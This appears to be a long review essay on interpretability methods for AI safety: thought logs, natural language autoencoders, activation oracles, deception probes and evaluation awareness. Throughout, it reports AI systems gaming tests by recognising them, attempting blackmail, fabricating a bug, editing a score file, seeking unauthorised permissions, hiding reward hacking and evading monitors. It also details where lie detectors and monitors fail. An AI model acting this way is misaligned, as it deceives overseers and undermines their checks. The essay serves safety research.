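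Their main example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour on these tests fell to 0%, but this was misleading because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

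They did this with very little understanding of how Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test or what determined its response. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than a direction derived from one pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough. That seems fair for this case, although the experiment was narrow.

They still want reverse engineering to be one bet among several. They are disappointed with it because of superposition, the errors that remain in every learned dictionary, the way other components compensate when researchers remove one, and the difficulty of following an agent that uses tools over many steps. They admit that time and investment might overcome these problems. They also warn that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but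 miss a model that deceives people strategically.

Anthropic's team similarly aimed to decompose models into parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that most of the team's work should now help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of the mechanisms, but translating activations into text was going well enough for Anthropic to use such tools in its monitors. Lindsey added that the tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

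The team is continuing some research on machinery, including the causes of unwanted behaviour and the basic science of how models think and generalise. In one of its preliminary updates, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether steering with that feature will change what the model does. People who read a model's thoughts could also use a result like this to judge which readings matter.

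One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a practical plan. The commenter argued that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics, and would have done worse by considering only projects likely to be useful within ten years. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do, which is hard to prove or disprove.

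*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different criticism, that this approach produces neither understanding nor the best practical tools. A description of an activation doesn't show which part of the activation produced it, and the model that writes the description may invent the thought it is supposed to detect. How serious these problems are depends on whether people can check the descriptions.

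### A log of beliefs and desires

The philosopher David Chalmers has a more ambitious idea of what reading contents could achieve. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes a *thought log*, a running list of everything an AI system believes, wants or otherwise has an attitude towards. For the text in which Anna wrongly believes that a red cup is blue, part of the log might look like this:

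| Attitude | What it is about |
|---|---|
| Believes | The cup is red |
| Believes | Anna thinks the cup is blue |
| Wants | To say what Anna thinks |

Unlike the list of words from a J-lens, the log would show how the contents fit together. It would also record control state, so a reader could use it to tell an honest model from a lying one that has the same beliefs.

One objection is that two networks with the same log could work differently, and so might behave differently on a new input. Suppose two models read where the key and the coin are, and both logs contain the right boxes. One model links items to boxes by their order in the text, and the other uses a signal that points directly to the box. With two items, nobody could tell the models apart or foresee from their logs how they might differ on a longer text. If there were twenty items, the model that relies on order might put the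 tenth in the wrong box, because order is unreliable in the middle of a long list.

This is a good objection to using a log to predict what a model will do, but a much weaker one to monitoring, because the log keeps recording as the model works. When the first model puts the tenth item in the wrong box, its log should contain the mistaken belief.

Chalmers suggests an extension, *mechanism logging*, that would partly answer the objection by also recording, where possible, the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. But people would have to understand those mechanisms to learn much from the record. Even the basic log would take the facts about a system's algorithm as input, perhaps along with facts about its surroundings, so Chalmers isn't proposing to ignore how the system works.

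No such log exists. Chalmers points out that for people we have only fragments of one, based mainly on their behavior and occasionally on known links between brain states and thoughts. Researchers can at least record every activation in a language model, but they need a way to turn activations into sentences.

### Turning an activation into a sentence

Imagine describing a picture over the phone to someone who has to redraw it. If the drawing closely matches the picture, the description must have contained a lot of the right information. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works in much the same way:

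1. Researchers run the model they want to study on some text and save one activation, h, from a middle or late layer.
2. A second copy of the model, the *activation verbaliser*, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens. It never sees the original text.
3. A third copy, the *activation reconstructor*, contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description and tries to rebuild h.
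4. The researchers measure how far the rebuilt activation is from h and use the error to train both the verbaliser and the reconstructor.

If AR(z) is the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise

error = average of ‖ h − AR(z) ‖²

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, because the right answer is always h. The verbaliser has to learn by reinforcement, since there is no correct description to copy. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the smallest error.

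Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − error / ( average of ‖ h − h̄ ‖² )

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, its score is 0.7.

At first, the verbaliser produces nonsense, because a model doesn't normally receive a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to read a piece of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of the text. This brought the score to around 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers admit that the summaries also give the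 verbaliser unknown biases about what a model's thoughts should look like.

The main training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. A penalty for drifting too far from the early summaries helps keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions in some runs became garbled while the score kept rising.

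The method has been especially useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original languages, and they found examples of this when they searched the data.

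### What the tests found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew roughly what an activation should contain. Descriptions generally became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do very well on these tests, so the results show that training helps but not that an NLA is the best way to get the information.

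A harder task was to find out whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. For each transcript, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from the response and counted the transcript as "aware" if the description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. Another model graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 they checked by hand.

In ordinary coding work at Anthropic, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

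Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so the researchers tried to change the belief and see whether the readings followed:

- They added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" in six evaluations. The readings rose or fell as expected in all six.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. A formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had "just synthesized" a compound and wanted to know what it was. Awareness was lower or unchanged in every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

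These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to the model's suspicion, but they don't measure how strong the suspicion is. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% confident, and sampling more than 50 tokens would probably raise the figure.

The method can also miss suspicions that the model states outright. In a test where Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote down its suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA detected it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant passage. But even the descriptions produced from tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

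### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. When Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the text never named. Further training didn't make such mistakes rarer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a claim was reliable. Claims about the general theme of a text were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test was too noisy to judge individual claims.

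Deleting a false but related claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. This may help explain the mistakes, since a wrong detail can still be useful for rebuilding the activation. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king still gives the reconstructor the information that the text is about Korean history.

The larger problem is that researchers measured these errors only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They have no such check for a claim that the model wants to mislead a grader. For this reason, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, avoids calling any description false. If an NLA describes a baking recipe as being about dogs, the description is probably wrong, but nobody can completely rule out that the model was representing dogs.

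NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the initial training on summaries. Describing a single activation then takes about 500 tokens of text. Reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and agents often produce much longer transcripts. Probes take far less compute, so a company might use them to monitor everything and use NLAs to investigate whatever the probes flag.

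### Asking about an activation

An NLA describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not include what a researcher wants to know. An *activation oracle* instead answers a particular question, such as what language a text is in. Like a verbaliser, an oracle is a copy of the model that takes an activation as input, but it is trained to answer questions with known answers and to predict the words before or after the activation. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025), found that oracles could answer questions unlike those in training and could reveal information in fine-tuned models they had not been trained on.

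A question can also give the oracle a hint. If someone asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess even if nothing in the activation supports it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles had only basic training, so better-trained ones may make fewer mistakes.

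*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way to reduce bias in the oracle's answers, since the oracle may tend to choose whichever option comes last. The researchers ask it whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", ask again with the two words swapped, and average the results. They repeat this with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model.

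Even an accurate answer may not come from the model's thoughts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can work out the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. Suppose the activation reveals that an engineer named Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut down an AI. The oracle might conclude that this sounds like a test, although the model it is reading never had that thought. The answer alone wouldn't show whether the oracle had read the thought or inferred it from the text.

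Oracles can also miss concepts that are present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An activation may contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words, so a "no" from an oracle is weak evidence that the thought is absent.

### Checking a reading

The simplest check is whether a different method gives the same result. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and gone back to its own result. The researchers then traced which features affected the output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and it attended more strongly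 to its own answer than to the tool's.

Agreement between methods is more convincing when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Tracing features is a good check on an NLA because it doesn't use a language model to write the explanation. An oracle is a worse check because the oracle and the verbaliser are both copies of a model and may fill gaps with the same plausible guesses. Methods that rely on words may also miss the same things. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the phrase that triggers it.

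A stronger check is to change the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the reading implies. Opus 4.6 was going to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description before the line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", but the change worked only about half the time and sometimes produced strange lines.

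This might have worked only by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided that problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but showed that the model would get a reward for an even one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" in the description to "penalty" and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no numbers, so the state seems to affect the choice as the description suggests. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

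An intervention can also change more than its designers intended. Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction for "this is a test" in Sonnet 4.5 might have contained something related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing more about what the direction does inside the model.

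Researchers can get around the lack of a right answer by building a model whose fault they already know. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper claimed that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, have 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide this.

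Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out what was wrong with this *model organism*. Agents with an NLA could discover that the model was knowingly exploiting reward models, even without access to its training data. Agents couldn't reliably do this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders didn't help. The NLA's output sometimes named the Oxford study. But the NLA didn't help agents find many more of the individual biases, and agents that could search the original documents did just as well without it.

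This test shows that an NLA can find one kind of hidden fault. The model had read about its fault in plain English, so the fault may have been unusually easy to put into words. A tendency that a model learned only from rewards might have no such description. Nanda and colleagues are cautious about model organisms for a similar reason: researchers can end up studying quirks that real models don't have.

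The result also depended on where the researchers looked. They read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The rabbit experiment had a similar problem. Replacing the activation outright did nothing in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where researchers had already located the planning. The researchers could read these thoughts without fully understanding the machinery, but they used some knowledge of it to choose where to read.

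Even a reading method that passes every check today could stop working if developers train against it. Dubach worries that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would teach it to get those descriptions. The model might do this by dropping the bad intention or by representing it in a way the verbaliser can't describe, and the descriptions would look the same in both cases.

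## Detecting deception

A model deceives someone when it represents one thing as true and acts to make them believe another. For example, suppose a model has read that the coin is in the blue box, and a visitor asks where it is. The model deceives the visitor if it answers "red" so that they will look in the wrong place. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

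Researchers can test each part of this definition. They can look for a state that represents where the coin really is and check whether the answer would mislead the visitor. It is harder to show that the model gave the answer *because* it would mislead. One test is to change what the visitor knows. If the visitor has already seen the coin in the blue box, lying is pointless, so a model that was trying to mislead them should stop.

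Smith and colleagues apply the same test to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs would play differently if they expected their opponent to see through the bluff.

Older definitions looked only at behaviour. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, counts behaviour as deceptive if it consistently gives others false beliefs that serve the agent's goals. This definition usefully includes deception by true statements. In the game *Hoodwinked*, AI agents that had to kill other players in secret said things like "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." Billy had died, so a detector of false statements would miss the deception. But a behavioural definition can't distinguish a plan to deceive from a habit that happens to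 serve the agent's goals.

Several things look like deception but aren't:

| What happens | Why it isn't deception |
|---|---|
| The model misreads the text and says "red" | It represents "red" as true |
| A user asks it to play a thief who lies about the coin | The user knows the answer is part of a story |
| Training has taught it to say "red" to anyone called Alice | The answer doesn't depend on what Alice will believe |
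| It considers saying "red", then says "blue" | It didn't act on the idea |

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a similar checklist. A language model that judges another model's responses must first consider ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, open fiction and a deception that the other model considered but abandoned. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the judge mustn't flag the response.

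### The same machinery for truth and lies

The main argument for studying content is that honest and deceptive runs use the same machinery. The same attention heads can find the box containing the coin whether the model then reveals the location or hides it. A complete diagram of the model would be identical for both runs, so a researcher would have to examine what the model represented during each run to tell which one contained the lie.

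The weights are certainly the same whether a model lies or answers honestly, but the two runs may not use the same parts of the model. A lie might involve attention heads that do nothing during an honest answer, and someone who knew which heads these were could watch them. But they would then be watching activations, and would have used the diagram of the model's machinery only to find where to look.

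There may be no single thought that marks deception. Suppose the visitor already believes, wrongly, that the coin is in the red box. A model that is about to correct them and a model that is about to encourage the mistake could both represent the coin as being in the blue box and the visitor as believing it is in the red one. The two models would differ in how they relate their own belief to the listener and the output. That relation is part of the control state, and a list of active concepts wouldn't show it. Steele and colleagues found something similar in simpler texts, where models chose between belief and reality at the question, not at the point where they stored the colours.

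A single concept can be misleading when read on its own. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions, and features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model became more aggressive when Anthropic suppressed these features. The features had apparently been part of thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

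Angelou and Smith (2025) argue in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* that deception is a description people apply when they treat a system as having beliefs and desires, and that no single variable in the computation has to match it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack but may have no feature for it, because the program chooses each move by a fresh search through possible positions. Angelou and Smith suggest looking instead for the abilities that strategic deception needs, such as modelling the world, the user and oneself, pursuing a long-term goal, and hiding one's reasoning.

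I think the reply is right about single concepts, but it doesn't make a lie any easier to identify from a diagram of the weights. The relation between belief, listener and output still exists only in a particular run. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether that relation leaves a consistent trace that a detector can learn.

### How well lie detectors work

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained simple probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. One training set contained the same statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learned a direction w that separates the two, and scored a new response by averaging over its tokens:

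score = average of ( w · h + b )

Here h is the activation at one token and b is a constant. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

AUROC, a common measure of such detectors, is the chance that a random deceptive response gets a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best probe got between 0.96 and 0.999. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

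Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be a problem if lies are rare. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, a detector that catches 95% of lies would correctly flag 95 out of 100,000 responses and wrongly flag about 1,000.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, and the researchers replayed their runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get activations. The probe therefore measured how GLM-4.7-Flash represented the Gemini agents' behaviour, and couldn't have read the agents' own thoughts.

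Later tests were much less encouraging than the first results. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, varies both the reason for lying and what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often failed when moved from one type of lie to another, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie, which is when reading a model's activations would be most useful.

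Many of the lies in these tests also come from models instructed to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates these from spontaneous lies. Its detectors scored 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one on both kinds together, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous lies alone. The overall scores stayed high because only 4 to 9% of the deceptive responses were spontaneous.

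One explanation is that the probes learn something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that separate lying from what often accompanies it. One test asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the true answer "(13)", which disobeys the instruction, with the false answer "[11]", which obeys it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the true answer. In other tests, false answers were more likely than true ones, or the character the model was playing privately held a false belief. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test.

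They also had three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and many probes failed to flag the false answers. These failures are less damaging, because they count anything that contradicts the model's usual belief as a lie, even if the user asked for the character. Under the definition used here, a probe may be correct not to flag a flat-earther's answers when the user requested that character. But "(13)" is not a lie under any reasonable definition. A new probe passed all three tests after being trained on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions, so better training data can fix at least some of these mistakes.

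Deception may also correspond to more than one feature in a model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments for wrong answers. They repeatedly found a direction that worked and removed it from the activations, until no useful direction remained. They found about 20 directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. This is evidence against a single "deception" feature, although some of these directions may carry the same information, and some may reflect the wrong answers rather than the deception.

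The best recent evidence that probes can work is in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The paper looks for *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements the model believes to be false, and so avoids the question of intent. The training set contains 163,016 transcripts, many of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply. The strongest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from several layers and many tokens.

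To check what an agent has just done, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in each answer in turn. If f is the probe's score, then

suspicion = f( "No" ) − f( "Yes" )

This turns many kinds of deception into the same simple lie. On a test of agents with a secret side task, the probe scored 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. But these agents were following instructions to sabotage, and spontaneous deception may be harder to detect.

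A more important experiment used two model organisms that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one was lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts looked alike. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Since the two models had different training, the probe could in principle have learned to tell the models apart instead of detecting the lie. But in a related test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with scores of up to 99.7%.

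This partly answers Angelou and Smith. A probe that reads many layers and tokens can pick up a relation that no single concept expresses, at least when a question forces the model to affirm or deny something. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar test of earlier detectors, using models that were trained to lie and whose beliefs researchers had verified. Detectors based on activations became much worse, while a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well. The paper also warns that a nearly perfect probe can do worse than chance on new data. The new probes clearly improve on these results, but they need testing on lies that researchers did not induce.

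### Why real examples are hard to find

Every score above depends on someone correctly labelling each response as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

Role play is one reason deception is hard to detect. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and nobody else knows about a recent incident. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it was probably writing a story, since it also described its "ramrod straight" posture and the adrenaline in its veins. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

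A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get it to admit that it wasn't. Asking it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so it wasn't just following an instruction to pretend. If Gemini represented itself as Qwen, its false statements about its identity were mistakes rather than lies.

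Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems:

- **Using the model's written reasoning as a label** works if the model writes that it intends to deceive. But it labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a detector might learn only to recognise deception that anyone could read.
- **Training a model to lie** gives researchers more examples, but the model may learn a reflex. It might also come to believe the false statement.
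- **Looking only for false statements** avoids having to prove intent, but researchers still have to show what the model believes.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues ran into these problems in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families by asking each question first neutrally and then under pressure, and checking whether the answers conflicted. About a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them with more information. They then trained Gemma models to say whether they had lied. The models' AUROC was 0.95 on the types of lie they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types.

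In some cases the models may not have been lying. Hopkins and colleagues put a star next to the correct answers in a series of examples, then put one next to a wrong answer. The model often chose the starred answer and explained it with plausible facts, without mentioning the star. It may not have known why it chose that answer. If so, training it to confess would mean training it to report something it had no access to.

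A 2026 contest, Aletheia's Quest, tested detectors on ten new sets of lies. In a retrospective, EleutherAI, a research organisation, notes that a judge could often catch these lies by checking facts, without understanding goals or intent. Smith and colleagues think agents may provide better examples, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. If a coding agent writes a bug and then reports finding it, there is much less doubt about what it knew.

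### Models that suspect a test

Even a good detector can't find deception in a test if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness".

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens, which lists words that an activation disposes the model to say, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had access to a company's emails, from which it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The J-lens had already shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

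They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran each of six versions 30 times:

| | Normal | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. That seems right, but it wasn't the only cause, since the model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Removing so many directions may also have changed more than the model's belief that the scenario was artificial, a problem Nanda and colleagues raised about the earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

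The result shows only that Sonnet's behaviour in the test was a poor guide to what it would do if it believed the threat, not that it was deceiving its testers. Blackmail is coercion rather than deception, and the model usually said openly that it thought it was in a test. Its refusal would be deceptive only if it were meant to mislead the testers about how it would behave elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues also turned the J-lens into a rough measure of evaluation awareness:

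awareness = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

Researchers calculated the score from the lens's output and averaged it over the middle layers. In transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, it matched the results from natural language autoencoders fairly well on where the model suspected a test (AUROC 0.85). It also fell when researchers rewrote the prompts to seem more realistic. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude, so a low score doesn't show that a test has fooled the model. The word "fictional" could also be active just because someone is discussing a novel.

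Evaluation awareness may affect some behaviours more than others. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic used a probe on Claude Mythos Preview and found evaluation awareness 8 to 17% of the time. Suppressing it made the model somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception. This is reassuring only if the suppression worked well, and nobody knows how much awareness it removed. More realistic tests would avoid that problem.

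### A fabricated bug and an edited score

The J-lens has also picked up signs of deception in released models. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in the core of an operating system and failed. It then decided to add one itself and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before it had written anything that suggested deception.

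In another case, the model had to improve a system's performance and edited the file that contained the score. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false figures, and "realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided to make the change. "Realistic" suggests that the model was considering how the numbers would look to someone else, which is the part of the definition a list of words usually misses.

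An activation verbaliser, which describes activations in sentences, produced a clearer reading of this kind for Mythos Preview. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model had come across the answer key to a test. In the verbaliser's description, the model planned to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious", and it then did so. This reading includes what the model knew, how it expected others to react and what it planned to write, so it is much better evidence of deception than the word "fake".

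The same word can stand for different things. In the blackmail test, "fake" meant that the model doubted the scenario. When Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, "fake" referred to text that someone else had written. In the session with the bug, it referred to the model's own fabrication. A search for "fake" in millions of transcripts would find all three, but only the last was a sign that the model was about to deceive someone.

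Some suspicious words may come from the prompt. In one case, Opus 4.6 silently corrected a calculator's wrong result, but "hiding" had appeared before the calculator returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues think the word appeared because the instructions described the model's tool use as private.

These audits show that the J-lens can help explain a known incident, but they can't provide a detection or false-alarm rate. The transcripts already showed that the model had added the bug and edited the score. In a small test, an AI agent used the J-lens to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. It did about as well as an agent with natural language autoencoders on four of the six transcripts, but the autoencoders had also supplied the reference answers, so the comparison isn't independent.

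### Deception by habit

Deception is hardest to detect from a model's particular thoughts when practice has made it automatic. It might then bypass the workspace, as many of Claude's routine tasks do.

Practice doesn't always have this effect. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had read documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud". These words had already appeared before the reinforcement learning, and they became more common after it. But they appeared even when the model had no test to cheat on, so they were evidence of a tendency rather than of deception in that run.

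A habit learned only from rewards, without documents that describe it, could be harder to see. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second model, which decides who gets the loan. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have planned to fool the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely. If so, it wasn't deceiving anyone under the definition used here, and a perfect deception detector would correctly not flag it, even though the applicants would still be treated unfairly.

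Knowing a model's machinery would help most if the model still works out the truth and a habit then replaces it. In the small models from *Reason to Rote*, the correct sum often ranked above the memorised wrong answer until the last layer, where the order reversed. If a large model replaced true answers in a similar way, an auditor who knew where this happened could compare the answer before and after that point on every run, even if the word "lie" never appeared.

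Auditors could also look for what triggers the habit. Suppose a model reports a fault to engineers but hides it from inspectors. Auditors could patch activations from a conversation with an engineer into one with an inspector, and find which heads carry information about the listener to the place where the model chooses its answer. If changing only that information made the model tell the inspector about the fault, they would have good evidence that the answer depended on who was listening, which a list of concepts would not show.

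Nobody has yet done this for a deceptive habit in a large released model. Even if someone did, the circuit wouldn't prove deception by itself, because a model also has to withhold information when it writes fiction, keeps a password secret or lets a student work out the answer. The auditor would still have to read what the model was withholding, from whom and why.

If the model never works out the truth, the auditor has nothing to compare. The loan model might go straight from an applicant's nationality to harsher wording. The auditor could then learn more from testing the model's behaviour, by changing only the nationality on an application and checking whether the summary becomes more critical.

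## Detecting goals

Changing the nationality on an application could show that the loan model is unfair, but not whether unfairness is its goal. If the model's goal were to get certain applicants loans, it might find other ways to help them after developers made its summaries fair. If it had only learned to describe the other applicants more harshly, correcting the wording would solve the problem.

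### What a goal could be

A shopping assistant that keeps steering customers towards one brand of shoes might have an internal state that represents "sell this brand" and a general planner that reads this state and works out what to say. The goal would then be content, and the state would be a slot that holds it. An investigator would look for the planner and the slot, then put a different brand in the slot. If the goal is stored this way, the assistant should start promoting the new brand just as skilfully, even in untested situations.

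The goal might instead be a set of tendencies spread through the weights. The model might tend to bring up the brand whenever a customer mentions running, and separately tend to play down complaints about the brand. Each tendency has its own trigger, and no single state has to represent selling the brand. An investigator would have to find each trigger, and removing one tendency would probably leave the others in place.

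The model may also contain nothing that corresponds to the goal. If the training text praised this brand more than others, the model would tend to praise it too. The description "it wants to sell this brand" would then predict many of its answers, just as people can describe a chess program as fond of an attack even if the program has no feature for that attack. In that case, an investigator could learn more by searching the training data and testing the description on new cases than by looking for an internal state that represents the goal.

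One model could have more than one kind of goal. It might plan how to do what a user asks but favour a particular brand out of habit.

### Retarget the Search

Goals held in a slot would be the most convenient for safety, because people could read and replace them. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes replacing them through a strategy called "Retarget the Search". Investigators would find the model's own concept of a good target, such as what the user intends, and the process that searches for plans. They would then set that process to aim at the concept.

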